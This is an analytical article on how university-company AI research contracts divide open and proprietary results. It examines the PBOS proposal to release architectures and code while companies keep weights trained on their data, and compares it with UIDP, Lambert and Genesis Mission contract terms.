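# Open and proprietary results in university-company AI research agreements: can the line be drawn at training for frontier models?

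## What research agreements divide and what a frontier model consists of

University-company research agreements are contracts for joint research that settle in advance who will own the results and who may use or publish them. A single artificial intelligence project can produce a paper, training code, a cleaned dataset, a test suite and a file of several billion model weights. Each is an artifact, a product that can be separated from the rest, so the parties can publish one and keep another private. Developing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, produces many artifacts.

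### What each side is after

Academics' careers depend on publishing, and on doing so before others do. According to *R2B Contracts* (2025), an article on contracts between research bodies and businesses, universities and research institutes exist mainly to produce and spread knowledge, and they may judge their staff on the number and quality of their papers. *University and business collaboration agreements*, the British government's guidance to the Lambert Toolkit of model research contracts, adds the legal point that publication is part of a charitable university's purpose.

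Companies pay for research hoping to gain an advantage over competitors, and that advantage shrinks if competitors learn the results at the same time. Not all of them want secrecy, however. The University-Industry Demonstration Partnership (UIDP), an association of companies and universities, publishes guidance on research contracts, and its *Contract Accord 6* (2020) describes a wide range of company positions. Some firms insist on exclusive rights to inventions. Others accept a free, non-exclusive licence, and a few ask the university to dedicate the invention to the public so that nobody can block them from using it. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the company needs to use a result or to stop others from using it.

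### The sponsored research agreement and its neighbours

In a sponsored research agreement, a company pays for or supports university research, and the contract specifies ownership, licences and publication rights. Usually one company funds one laboratory. The parties agree on a statement of work, a term and a budget, and the sponsor typically gets the first right to license any inventions or software, according to Stanford University's *For Companies*.

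When one firm hires another to do research, the client normally owns the results. *Academic Technology Transfer* (Contreras, 2022) explains that a company sponsoring university research typically does not get ownership automatically and often receives an option instead. In the book's sample clause, the sponsor has 60 days from notice of a patent application to say that it wants a licence, and the two sides then have three months to agree on terms. If they fail, the university may offer the licence to others, but for a year it may not offer anyone better terms without first offering them to the sponsor.

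The parties to a research agreement divide results that don't exist yet. Myriad Genetics was founded in 1991 to find a gene linked to breast cancer. It bought exclusive rights to whatever a University of Utah laboratory might discover in that area, and it did so before the laboratory had begun to look for the gene. In return, Myriad promised the university $250,000 for research, the patenting costs, a 1 percent royalty on testing revenue and a 2 percent stake in the company. According to Contreras, the university eventually received about $40 million.

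The terms of research agreements vary widely. The first of the seven two-party contracts in the Lambert Toolkit leaves the results with the university and gives the company a non-exclusive licence. The fifth, which suits research done purely as a paid service, gives the company all the results and bars the university from publishing them or reusing them in its own research. The other six permit academic publication, though they allow it to be delayed and, in exceptional circumstances, prohibited.

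Money and data also pass between companies and universities in other ways, and the form chosen can determine, before any negotiation, whether academics may publish. With a gift, the company permanently gives money or property and gets no say in return. Under UIDP's *Contract Accord 11* (2020), a gift cannot come with a defined statement of work, previews of papers or intellectual property rights for the donor. Gifts leave academics free to publish, but they make up a small fraction of what companies give, because companies usually want something back.

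A consultancy is a personal contract between a professor and a company. The university is not a party to it, as the University of Iowa reminds its faculty, and the professor alone carries the obligations. Consultants are supposed to give advice, and NC State University's *Consulting FAQs* tells research staff to use a sponsored agreement for research instead. Some consulting contracts also claim inventions that the professor makes in the university job.

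Data use agreements cover the transfer of non-public data, either as separate contracts or as clauses inside a sponsored research agreement. The usual terms in UIDP's *Contract Accord 14* (2020) include permitted uses, the return or destruction of the data, the provider's review of publications, the user's duties regarding derived data, and the handling of any new intellectual property made with the data. A laboratory that accepts such terms to get a dataset may have given up some control over the model before the main negotiation starts.

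Consortia bring in several companies at once, usually for research at a stage where none of them expects to compete. Stanford's version requires at least two corporate members. The current form of Stanford University's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (1982) gives no member special intellectual property rights and makes results available to members and the general public alike. Berkeley set up an AI consortium, the BAIR Open Research Commons, in 2019. Facebook AI (2019) listed its partners as Facebook, Amazon, Google, Samsung and Wave Computing. The university and its commercial partners were to share the outcomes and intellectual property jointly, according to Fierce Electronics' *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research*. Because sharing results among partners does not mean releasing them to the public, an academic can infer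 little about what may be published from the word "consortium" alone.

### Background, foreground and three kinds of protection

Lawyers divide a project's intellectual property into background and foreground, according to when and where it arose. Background is what each party brings to the project. The definition in UIDP's *Intellectual Property Quick Guide* also includes related work that a party develops during the project but wholly independently of it. Foreground is what the project creates. If a laboratory brings a training method from an earlier grant and a company brings ten years of customer records, both are background. If they develop a better method together, that method is foreground. Companies worry particularly about background that nobody mentioned. UIDP's *Contract Accord 5* (2020) describes their fear of paying for a result and then finding that an older university patent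 blocks its use.

An AI contract needs to define foreground carefully. UIDP's accord on foreground limits the term to potentially patentable inventions and leaves copyright, software and "other research results" (data, findings, methods and know-how that can be neither patented nor copyrighted) to separate accords. The Lambert Toolkit instead uses one broad term, "Results", for whatever the parties identify or develop during the project. A training log is a result in the broad sense, but a clause about patentable inventions would not cover it. From here on, "foreground" has the broad sense.

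Three kinds of legal protection matter, and publication affects each of them differently:

- A patent stops others from commercially making, using or selling an invention without the owner's consent, generally for 20 years from filing, as WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains; publishing before filing can destroy the right to one.
- Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, such as the text of a program, but not the underlying idea or method, in the summary of the University of Cincinnati's *Comparison of Types of Intellectual Property*; it survives publication, though readers are then free to use the ideas.
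- A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its holder makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Under the test in USPTO's *Trade secret policy*, from the US patent office, protection has no time limit but ends as soon as any of its elements fails, so publication ends it.

The effect of publication on patent rights depends on the country. In Europe, an invention disclosed before filing can still be patented only in narrow cases, such as a breach of confidence in the six months before filing, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk's *Patent filings disclosure and IP strategy going international* (2020). American law is more lenient. The older statute gave inventors a year after publication to file, according to *Loss of Right/Statutory Bars Under §102(b)*, and the exceptions in the present statute are broadly similar, as *Prior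 Art Under Post-AIA 35 U.S.C. §102(a)* describes.

A short delay in publication can satisfy both sides when the company wants a patent, because the company can file before the academic publishes. If the company relies on trade secrets instead, a review period does not resolve the conflict, because the company will object to publication next year for the same reason it objects today.

In the United States, publicly funded research is also subject to the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities keep inventions made with federal funds. Before the Act, federal agencies followed different rules about who owned the inventions they paid for, and Contreras cites an estimate that industry had licensed only 5 percent of some 30,000 federally owned patents. In return for the right to keep inventions, universities must disclose each one to the government, choose within two years of disclosure whether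 to keep it, and file for patents if they do. The government gets a paid-up licence to use the invention, and the inventors get a share of the royalties.

The Bayh-Dole Act does not by itself transfer ownership from the inventor to the university. Mark Holodniy, a research fellow at Stanford, signed a form saying he would "agree to assign" inventions to the university. He later signed a visitor's form at the company Cetus with the words "do hereby assign", which took effect at once. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not automatically give Stanford ownership. The University of Iowa still tells its faculty that the Act "vests title" in the university, a reading the Court rejected. A drafter should check the wording of the researchers' own assignments, including those of students and visitors. The Act also covers only inventions, so a federal grant does not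 bring a dataset or a training log under it.

### How developers make a frontier model

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they make them. The fullest public account covers a less capable family of models. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from a Swiss public project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Parameters are roughly the same as weights, the numbers inside a model that training sets and that determine what it does. Developers of open-weight models publish those numbers and often little else. Developers of fully open models, including Apertus, also publish the data, code and records that outsiders need to study or repeat the training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in capability, so Apertus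 can show the order of work and the kinds of artifact involved, but it is a poor guide to what a frontier company would agree to release.

Developers first gather text data from web crawls and other sources, then filter it, remove duplicates and decide how much of each source to use. For the first Apertus models, released in September 2025, the team assembled 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. It removed personal information and honoured website owners' opt-outs, even in crawls made before the opt-outs.

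A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. Developers usually derive its vocabulary from data, by selecting strings that occur often in a sample. The Apertus 1.0 vocabulary had 131,072 entries. The team added 131,072 codes for images, 4,096 for audio and 200 reserved slots so that the next version could take in pictures and sound, for a total of 266,440 entries.

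The architecture is the design of the network, including how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how they connect. Before training, it is just code and a configuration file, and the weights are random and useless. Developers usually compare designs in small trial runs, called ablations, that change one thing at a time. The records of those trials can be as valuable to a competitor as the chosen design, because they show which ideas to skip.

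Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Given the preceding tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model its ability to use language and a great deal of knowledge. During pretraining, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

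Mid-training is a newer and looser term for the training between pretraining and post-training. The model generally still learns by predicting the next token, but the data is more selective, with harder material, longer documents and new kinds of input. Xu and colleagues describe work of this kind as "continued pretraining". They took the finished Apertus 1.0 models and trained the smaller one on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on about 2 trillion. This added images and audio and quadrupled the amount of text the model can handle at once, to 262,144 tokens. The result is the base model, which is the model before post-training. Teams draw the line between pretraining and mid-training in different places, so a contract that uses either term has to define it.

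Post-training turns the base model into a product people can use. The Apertus team began with supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It then used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, rewarding successful attempts. Next, it trained the model to favour the better of two answers. The team gave the smaller model a last round of training to bring it closer to the Apertus charter, a public document on how the models should behave. Each of these steps needs its own data and leaves its own checkpoint.

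Developers evaluate a model throughout its development, though they do most of the testing at the end. The Apertus tests cover knowledge, instruction following, images, speech, tool use and safety, and the team also checked by hand whether the models would help with weapons and cyberattacks. Developers also use test results during the work, to choose the data mix or checkpoint that scores best.

The table gives the main artifacts from each step, next to what the Apertus team released.

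| Step | Artifacts it leaves | Apertus release |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Raw and cleaned data; filtering code; the data mix (how much of each source); records of origin and licence | Preparation code; a list of all training datasets with versions and licences; the project's own datasets |
| Tokenizer | Tokenizer code; vocabulary; tokenized copies of the data | The tokenizer for text, images and audio |
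| Architecture | Design description; model code; configuration files; results of ablations | Design and ablations in the technical report; code |
| Pretraining | Training code; recipe (settings and schedule); training logs; checkpoints | Code, recipe and checkpoints of Apertus 1.0 |
| Mid-training | A second data mix; long-document data; a further recipe and logs; base model weights | Code and recipe; base models in both sizes |
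| Post-training | Example answers; preference data; checkable problems and the programs that grade them; behaviour guidelines; a checkpoint per stage; final weights | Finetuning and preference data; code; the charter; stage checkpoints; final models |
| Evaluation | Benchmarks; code that runs them; scores; safety findings | Test code for text and other media; scores in the report |

Xu and colleagues name nine model repositories, fourteen code repositories and seven datasets in their main list alone. A public project with open data can put all of these online. When a company is involved, the academic partner's right to publish is open to negotiation for almost every entry in the table, because the company may own the data, may have paid for the computing, or may not want a rival to learn which recipe worked. A contract template from May 2026, PBOS ("Protect-the-Business / Open-Source-the-Science"),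 would divide the artifacts by whether they have been through training on the company's data.

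## The proposal to divide results at training

Two Yale academics and a co-author at eBay developed PBOS. In *Position*, Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026) argue that companies and universities should adopt a common default for who owns machine-learning results, instead of settling ownership contract by contract. The university would own and publish architectures, training code, benchmarks and untrained models. The company would keep any weights trained on its private data. The authors wrote the rule for a company with a valuable dataset and say little about companies whose main asset is the model itself.

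### The negotiation behind it

In spring 2024 a group of university researchers wanted to train an AI agent to haggle over prices on a large peer-to-peer marketplace. The company had millions of transcripts of real negotiations, which the researchers had the methods and people to study. Before the research could start, lawyers spent months exchanging dozens of drafts of the agreement. According to Bergemann and colleagues, who do not name the marketplace, the main disagreement was over which results the researchers could publish, rather than money, access or the scope of the research.

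Under its first draft, the company would have owned "all results, reports, analytical models, inventions, software or methodologies developed during the research", including the architecture, the training code and arguably the paper. The clause is close to the Lambert Toolkit's fifth contract, which is for paid services.

The researchers then joined the negotiation and proposed a definition of "The Science". In the final agreement, this term covers mathematical equations, model architectures, algorithmic descriptions and visual exhibits that contain no data. It also covers untrained models, models trained only on public data, and models trained on data from simulations that use publicly available tools. All of this is "University Work Product", and the company has no ownership claim to it. Any model trained on company data belongs to the company, whoever designed the architecture.

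Bergemann and colleagues conclude that scientists have to take part in such negotiations. It takes technical knowledge to judge whether an architecture reveals anything about the data behind it, and they expect lawyers working alone either to claim everything for the company or to write something vague that postpones the argument until there is a paper to publish. They add that AI tools now let researchers work with contract language without becoming lawyers. These claims are plausible, but the evidence is a single negotiation with nothing to compare it to. They also write that such collaborations "routinely fail to launch", but give no count. The one they describe was slow but did reach a contract.

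The authors' argument about what is at stake is stronger. If academics can't access negotiation transcripts, user behaviour data or production logs, research on those subjects will happen only inside companies, if at all. The authors expect a standard contract to help this research most, though they call this a conjecture.

The claim that no standard framework exists needs some qualification, because the Lambert Toolkit has offered model contracts for years. Pearce's *New research agreement opens up for universities and companies* also presented a template for "sponsored libre research agreements", which are intended for open-source work and should save time on reporting, embargoes and legal review. That template suits companies that already work with free software or open hardware, but a marketplace that wants to keep its transcripts private would have little use for it. PBOS adds a way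 to split the results of one machine-learning project so that some are fully open and others fully closed.

### What the contract provides

Of the template's three "pillars", Bergemann and colleagues call the definition of the science load-bearing. The contract has to list types of artifact, because a phrase such as "academic purposes" only postpones the dispute over what it covers.

Their general proposal lists training code and benchmarks among the open artifacts, but the definition they report from their own signed agreement mentions neither. The term "algorithmic descriptions" might include a code repository, or only the pseudocode in a paper. A university that intends to release source code should include the words "source code" in the definition.

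To protect the company's business, the proposal makes anything trained on proprietary data the company's exclusive commercial property. The university gets a research licence to the trained model. Researchers may run evaluations on it, generate results and publish the findings, but they may not deploy, distribute or sell it. Training on private data takes place on the company's own machines, and the weights leave those machines only under the research licence. The company gets a free, non-exclusive licence to use the university's part for any purpose. Even when the university plans to publish its part, this licence covers the company until the release, and also if the release never happens.

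Under the remaining pillar, the university commits to releasing the open part under a permissive licence, which stops the company from later claiming that the architecture or code is confidential. Bergemann and colleagues see a further benefit for the company, because researchers who have given their work away no longer have an incentive to commercialise it. The company therefore gets "a scientific contributor, not a latent competitor". This seems too strong, since a permissive licence lets anyone build a business on the code, including the people who wrote it and know it best.

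Before publication, the company has 30 days to check the paper's figures and tables for private information. If the paper contains something patentable, the company can ask for a delay of up to 90 days. If that delay starts only when the review ends, the longest wait is about four months. The authors do not explain who would file the patent, or how a patent on part of The Science would fit with the promise to release it. That depends partly on the licence, because some permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0, also license the contributors' patents.

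Bergemann and colleagues want the contract to be short enough for an engineer and a lawyer to read in an afternoon. They offer a template, a set of clauses and guidance on GitHub, and invite criticism. No one seems to have published a reply to the proposal yet.

One criticism is that PBOS only partly meets a need they themselves identify for academics, which is to release artifacts "sufficient for replication". Outsiders would get the architecture and code, and could try the method on their own data. They could not rerun the reported experiment or test the reported model, because the company keeps the transcripts and weights. This hardly matters for a paper whose contribution is a new training method, but it matters a great deal for a paper about how people bargain on the marketplace, since nobody outside the project could check the finding.

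### Three claims for the boundary

Bergemann and colleagues claim that their boundary tracks the information an artifact contains, that it gives clean ownership, and that the parties can audit it.

The argument about information is that weights trained on private data absorb patterns from that data and may leak some of it, while an untrained network contains none. This is correct, but less helpful for artifacts that contain private data without any training. A benchmark made from real marketplace negotiations would contain the company's records in plain text, yet the proposal would release benchmarks. Presumably it means only benchmarks built from public or simulated material, in which case the contract should specify that.

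They also treat two tests as one. Sometimes they ask whether an artifact has been trained on proprietary data, and sometimes whether proprietary data "has influenced the artifact's content". The second test is much broader. If the researchers try twenty learning rates and keep the one that works best on the transcripts, the transcripts have influenced the chosen rate, though nobody would say the rate was trained on them.

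Each listed artifact has a single owner, so none is jointly owned. But the lists are short and omit tokenizers and training logs, both of which the Apertus project produced.

The case for auditing rests on file size. Trained weights are large and stay on company machines, so transfer logs will show if they leave. This works for a complete model, but less well for the small add-ons that many researchers now train instead. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) used one such method, LoRA, in the reinforcement learning of a 14-billion-parameter model for *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, a study of AI bargaining. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which here amounted to less than 1 percent of the model. At two bytes each, those weights, numbering under 140 million, take up less than 300 megabytes, compared with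 about 28 gigabytes for the whole model. A log would still record the transfer, but auditors could overlook it much more easily.

Transfer logs also cannot show what data a model was trained on. A university that wants to release a model because it was trained only on public data needs records of the training data, and PBOS as described does not require anyone to keep them.

### Two meanings of "pre-training"

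The paper's full title calls for a "pre/post-training boundary", a phrase most machine-learning researchers will misread because they use pretraining and post-training to mean successive stages of making a model. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues use the words this way in *Transitioning from Pre-training to Post-training*, the description of a workshop at the NeurIPS conference. They ask how choices in pretraining determine the success of later methods such as supervised finetuning, and how those methods reshape the base model.

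In PBOS, a "pre-training artifact" is something that involved no training on proprietary data, and a "post-training artifact" is a set of weights that did. A base model that a company pretrains on its own customer records is therefore a post-training artifact, although it has had no post-training in the usual sense. A chatbot that has been fully post-trained on only public examples is a pre-training artifact. A month earlier, two of the three PBOS authors had used "pre-training" in its ordinary sense in the bargaining study, where Bergemann and colleagues partly blame "pre-training objectives" for making language models too agreeable to negotiate well.

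It would be safer to keep both words out of a contract. From here on, "untrained artifact" means what PBOS calls a pre-training artifact, such as an architecture or training code. The two readings of the title lead to two different rules:

- **Data-exposure rule:** release whatever has had no training on proprietary data, and keep whatever has. This is the PBOS rule.
- **Training-stage rule:** release what pretraining uses and produces, including the base model, and keep what post-training uses and produces.

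Bergemann and colleagues write that the dividing line is exposure to proprietary data, wherever the weights came from. They do not argue for the training-stage rule. If a project tunes a public model on company data, the original weights stay open and the tuned ones belong to the company. But a lawyer who asks an engineer what "pre-training" means will probably end up with the training-stage rule, so it matters how much the two rules differ.

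| Artifact | Data-exposure rule | Training-stage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Release | Release |
| Tokenizer | Release if its vocabulary comes from public text; keep if it comes from company data | Release |
| Base model trained on public web text | Release | Release |
| Base model trained on licensed data | Keep, if the contract treats licensed data as proprietary | Release |
| Tuned model | Keep if any of the training data was proprietary; otherwise release | Keep |

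The tokenizer is a minor case, but a vocabulary drawn from marketplace messages could include product names or stock phrases that the company regards as private. PBOS does not mention tokenizers, and the table entry is based on the assumption that building a vocabulary counts as training.

The wording does not clearly cover licensed data. Suppose a company pays a publisher for a news archive and pretrains a model on it. The model is not part of The Science, because it did not learn "only" from public data. It also does not clearly belong to the company, unless "company data" includes data the company has licensed. A drafter can fix this with a definition, which matters for a frontier developer that buys a lot of text.

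Public models raise a similar problem. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the weights of a public checkpoint contain no proprietary information. If an open-weight model's training data is secret, a laboratory can't show that the model was trained only on public text. The sponsor needs to know whether the model was trained on the sponsor's own data, and the contract could use that as the test.

The bargaining study shows how the data-exposure and training-stage rules can lead to different outcomes for a tuned model. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two open-weight Qwen3 models to imitate simulated negotiations in which another model, DeepSeek-R1, played both buyer and seller. They then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The goods came from 2,332 listings in a research dataset of Craigslist advertisements and in Amazon price histories. If those listings count as public data,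 the data-exposure rule would allow the release of the tuned weights, provided that "publicly available tools" includes a commercial model that anyone can pay to use. The training-stage rule would keep the weights closed. After both rounds of training, the models performed within about two percentage points of the originals on most measures, so secrecy would have protected little commercial advantage and no private records.

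For a company like the marketplace, the training-stage rule has a worse fault, since it would release a base model pretrained on private records. The data-exposure rule is clearly better for such a company. A frontier developer has a different worry, because both rules would release a base model trained on public web text, which may be the most expensive thing the developer has ever made.

### AlphaGo, PaLM and GPT-3

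Bergemann and colleagues argue that companies would accept the boundary because they already observe it with their own staff. DeepMind published a paper on its Go program AlphaGo, Google on its language model PaLM, and OpenAI on GPT-3, but all three companies withheld the weights. The authors take this as evidence that the science alone gives no competitive advantage and that the trained model is what needs protecting. However, these cases support the data-exposure rule only if the companies withheld the weights because of the data in them.

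*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo's main network learned from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games by strong players on the KGS Go Server. A faster, simpler network used 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. The program then generated over 30 million more positions by playing against itself. Game records from other people's servers are very different from a company's confidential customer data, but *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) reports that outsiders found it hard to obtain that many games. The first AlphaGo alone does not settle the question.

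AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, is a much clearer case because it learned entirely from games against itself, which left no private dataset to protect. DeepMind still released neither the source code nor the weights. Tanksley and Wunsch attribute this to cost and commercial value, though they are reading DeepMind's motives from outside. They put its computing bill at many millions, before labour and failed attempts, and estimate that releasing the code and weights would have cut the cost of replication by several orders of magnitude. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives a more charitable account, in which DeepMind hid nothing and outsiders simply could not get enough computing power.

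The Go programs also fit PBOS badly because DeepMind published only the paper and kept everything else, including the training code, which PBOS would open. Volunteers wrote their own version for chess, Leela Chess Zero. *Neural Networks for Chess* counts 1,323 changes to Leela's code and, guessing at two hours for each, estimates about 2,600 hours of unpaid work.

GPT-3 learned mostly from a filtered crawl of the public web, with smaller amounts from selected web pages, books and Wikipedia. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access through an API, which lets other programs use the model, instead of releasing the weights. The revenue would pay for research, the models were so large that few others could afford to run them, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the model, which it could not do once the weights were public. OpenAI later repeated the points about revenue and misuse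 in a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency. OpenAI did not include private data among its reasons in 2020, though companies do not always give all their reasons.

PaLM is harder to interpret. According to Google's paper, about half of its training data was social media conversations, and the rest was web pages, books, code, Wikipedia and news. Google assembled this data and did not release it, so concern about the data could have played a part, but so could the expense of training a model with 540 billion parameters. Since either explanation fits, PaLM is only weak evidence for the data-exposure rule.

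The authors describe the competitive asset as a model trained on "the company's data and compute", but their rule considers only the data. This omission doesn't matter for the marketplace, whose model is valuable because of transcripts that nobody else has. But a frontier developer may train largely on text that its rivals can also collect, and much of what sets its model apart is the computing power it paid for and its skill in using it.

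Read literally, PBOS classifies weights trained only on public data as open science. If a university laboratory and a frontier company pretrained a new model on public web text, using the company's computers, the model would be University Work Product under the definition in the signed agreement. The university would release it under a permissive licence, so the company would have paid to train a model that its competitors had the same right to use. A frontier company seems unlikely to agree to that.

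Two details of the wording could make the proposal worse for the company. In their general description, Bergemann and colleagues treat models trained on "public or synthetic data" as open, but omit the agreement's limit to publicly available tools. A small model trained on the answers of the company's best unreleased model would then count as open science, because those answers are synthetic data. They also write that The Science belongs to the university "regardless of whether" it arose in the collaboration. They probably mean that the collaboration gives the company no claim, but the wording could also cover models the company built by itself.

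Both problems can be fixed simply, by keeping the limit on synthetic data and confining The Science to foreground and the university's own background. The computing is harder to deal with. A frontier company could ask for a clause that lets it keep any weights it paid to train, whatever the data. But the case for PBOS is that weights belong to the company when they contain its information, and a model trained on public text contains none. The company would have to argue instead that it should keep the weights because it paid for the training, and a sponsor can make the same argument about the code and the architecture.

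## Deciding who owns the code, the data and the trained weights

Research contracts usually assign ownership by legal type, with separate rules for inventions, software, data and everything else. This works reasonably well for a patent or a code repository. But trained weights could fall under several of these rules or none, and which rule applies can determine whether the university may publish the model.

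### How standard contracts sort results

The table summarises the usual allocation under the UIDP accords. UIDP does not classify AI artifacts, so the examples in the last column are an interpretation.

| Legal type | Usual owner | What the company usually gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patentable invention | Employer of the inventors | A non-exclusive licence, or an option to negotiate an exclusive one | A new training method |
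| Copyrighted work | Employer of the authors | A free licence, at least for internal research and development | Project reports, documentation |
| Software | Employer of the programmers | The same, often with an option on exclusive rights | Training code, evaluation code |
| Data supplied for the project | Often unstated; the provider controls access | Control over use, if it is the provider | Marketplace transcripts |
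| Other research results | The university keeps the original records | A free licence for any purpose | Training logs, failed trials |

Each party owns what its own employees invent, and the two share what they invent together. A company that signs a contract with no invention clause gets no rights in the university's inventions. Even under an exclusive licence, the university keeps the right to use the invention in its own research and teaching, a right UIDP describes as generally not negotiable.

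Universities also tend to own the software that their employees write. UIDP's *Contract Accord 16* (2019) distinguishes source code, which programmers write, from object code, the version compiled for a computer to run. Some universities will give a company object code they developed specifically for it, but they are less willing to give up the source code, which they need for further research. This resembles the PBOS split, where training code corresponds to source code and weights to object code.

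The comparison between weights and object code is flawed because a university gives up more by assigning weights. Anyone with the source code and a compiler can make the object code again, but a university that keeps the training code can't make the weights again without the company's data and a lot of computing.

The rules on data are vaguer. A database may draw on so many sources that its ownership is hard to establish, and UIDP notes that data clauses often omit ownership for this reason. Instead, the provider acts as a steward and decides who may use the data and how. UIDP also does not recommend an owner for derived data or for new intellectual property made with the supplied data, and trained weights could plausibly count as both.

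Under UIDP's *Contract Accord 4* (2019), the university may publish other research results and decide which third parties may use them. If trained weights count as such results, a university could claim the right to publish a model trained on its sponsor's private records, and the sponsor would have to rely on the confidentiality clause to prevent publication.

The accord recognises one exception. In rare cases, a result may be "solely and directly related to proprietary information or materials supplied by the Company". Companies would then expect the contract's invention provisions to apply. This is the closest that the accords come to a clause for trained weights, but it gives a company much less than PBOS does:

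- UIDP presents it as the industry's view and leaves it out of the principles meant for both sides, which say only that exclusive rights to such results are rare and need separate negotiation.
- The invention provisions usually give the company an option on something the university owns. They would not make the weights the company's property.
- Few models would meet the word "solely". A model pretrained on public text and then tuned on marketplace transcripts owes most of its abilities to the public text. A model trained from scratch on the transcripts comes closer.

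A company that wants to own the weights should therefore ask for a clause that names them.

### What the law protects in a set of weights

Copyright is an uncertain basis for owning weights. American law requires a work to show at least minimal creativity, and according to UIDP's *Contract Accord 8* (2019), lists of data points and mechanical assemblies of existing material do not qualify. People write the training code, but an optimisation program calculates the weights, and nobody chooses the individual numbers. Developers do make creative choices about which texts to include, and copyright can protect an original selection of data, but it is doubtful that this protection would extend to weights calculated from those texts.

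Trade secrecy fits trained weights better. Weights that a company keeps on its own servers, with access limited to a few people, are valuable because competitors don't have them. For practical purposes, whoever controls the copies owns the weights, though trade secrecy does not stop a competitor from training a similar model independently.

A clause that assigns "all intellectual property rights in the weights" may transfer nothing if no such rights exist. A contract is safer if it states who may hold copies, who may run the model and for what purpose, and who must delete it and when. Likewise, if copyright does not cover the weights, a licence condition on an open release, such as crediting the developer, may not bind someone who downloads the file without agreeing to a contract.

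### Ownership according to contribution

The Lambert Toolkit's model contracts mostly avoid the need to separate code, data and weights because they treat the results together. The terms depend on how much each side contributes. Under *University and business collaboration agreements*, the company normally pays the full economic cost of the research for a non-exclusive licence in the first contract, and the full market rate for complete ownership in the fifth.

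The contracts in between are compromises. Under the second, the company can call for negotiations over an exclusive licence, and under the third, it can call for negotiations over outright ownership. Under the fourth, the company owns the results, but the university may still use them in research. Under Agreement 4A, added in 2016, each side owns the results it is going to exploit and may use the other's for research.

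The guidance counts intellectual effort, background, materials, facilities and staff as contributions, as well as money. Computing would presumably count as money or facilities, so a frontier developer whose model was trained only on public text could claim the weights because it supplied the computers. PBOS would deny it the weights.

Weighing contributions across the whole project can disadvantage the university, because a company that spends $20 million on computing could claim the architecture and the training code along with the weights. Agreement 4A allows the parties to consider each result separately instead, but they have to identify those results in the project plan.

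### The Genesis Mission templates

The US government has written contract templates for AI research. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), posted on 31 March, contains draft terms for the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science using the department's data, supercomputers and national laboratories. The department has more freedom to set terms in "other transactions", which are federal agreements that are neither procurement contracts nor grants.

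Each project has a funding agreement with the department, to which the parties attach one of two patent appendices and one of two data appendices. The team members then have until 90 days after the award to sign a project agreement among themselves, which must allocate the rights in AI artifacts.

The templates define "AI artifact" broadly to include datasets, code, pipelines, models (expressly including their architecture and weights), prompts, outputs, documentation, test suites and synthetic data. Because the term also covers anything "created, used, or improved" in the project, the templates add two narrower terms. Project artifacts are those the parties develop in the project, and background artifacts are those a party owned or controlled before the project began.

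This list is better than the one in PBOS, but the two narrower terms leave a gap. A model that a company develops independently during the project is not a project artifact, and on a literal reading it is not a background artifact either. UIDP's definition of background includes such parallel work, and a frontier developer that continually trains new models would want the same wording.

**The open and proprietary appendices.** Under the open data appendix, the government gets unlimited rights in all the data the team delivers. It may use the data for any purpose, give copies to the public and let others do the same. The templates define data as recorded information in any form, so delivered weights appear to qualify. The team may still claim copyright. "Open" refers to what the government may do with the data, and the appendix does not itself require anyone to publish anything.

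The proprietary appendix protects two kinds of material. Data the company developed outside the project at its own expense stays largely within the government, with limited disclosures to contractors and evaluators. The team can also mark the project's curated datasets and model data as protected, which prevents the government from publishing them for a fixed number of years that the template leaves blank. The government then gets unlimited rights, so even the proprietary choice only delays openness. Some results get no protection, including general test results that demonstrate a technical breakthrough and research data contained in publications.

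The template for the data use agreement between a national laboratory and an outside participant lets either side mark the project artifacts it generates as protected for five years. After that, the parties may release them "under agreed terms", but they don't have to. A model released then will be useful for studying how developers trained it, though it is unlikely to be anywhere near the frontier.

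**Three options for a tuned model.** By default, each party owns the artifacts it develops alone, and the parties jointly own those they develop together. For fine-tuned models, meaning existing models that the project has trained further, the data use agreement offers three choices:

| | Who owns the weights | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | The party that developed them | Use remains subject to the licences of the original model and other background artifacts |
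| Option B | Both parties jointly | Use remains subject to any background licences needed |
| Option C | The participant owns the task-specific weights | The laboratory owns the architecture and training code; each licenses the other for government purposes and the project |

Option C is close to the PBOS split, and it shows that a large public funder considers such a division workable enough to offer. But PBOS gives a company the weights because they contain its data, whereas Option C gives the participant the task-specific weights regardless of who supplied the data. In the Genesis Mission, much of the data comes from the national laboratories. The participant may also be a university, in which case the academics would own the weights and the laboratory would own the code.

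Option C doesn't require the laboratory to publish the architecture and code either. Both parties have to agree to any open-source release. A university that chose Option C thinking it was adopting PBOS would get PBOS's division of ownership but not its commitment to open science.

The contract also needs to define "task-specific weights". With a method such as LoRA, the new weights are in a separate file, so the parties can easily separate them from the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight in the model, so no subset is specific to the task. The contract could define the term as the complete tuned model or as the difference between the tuned and original weights.

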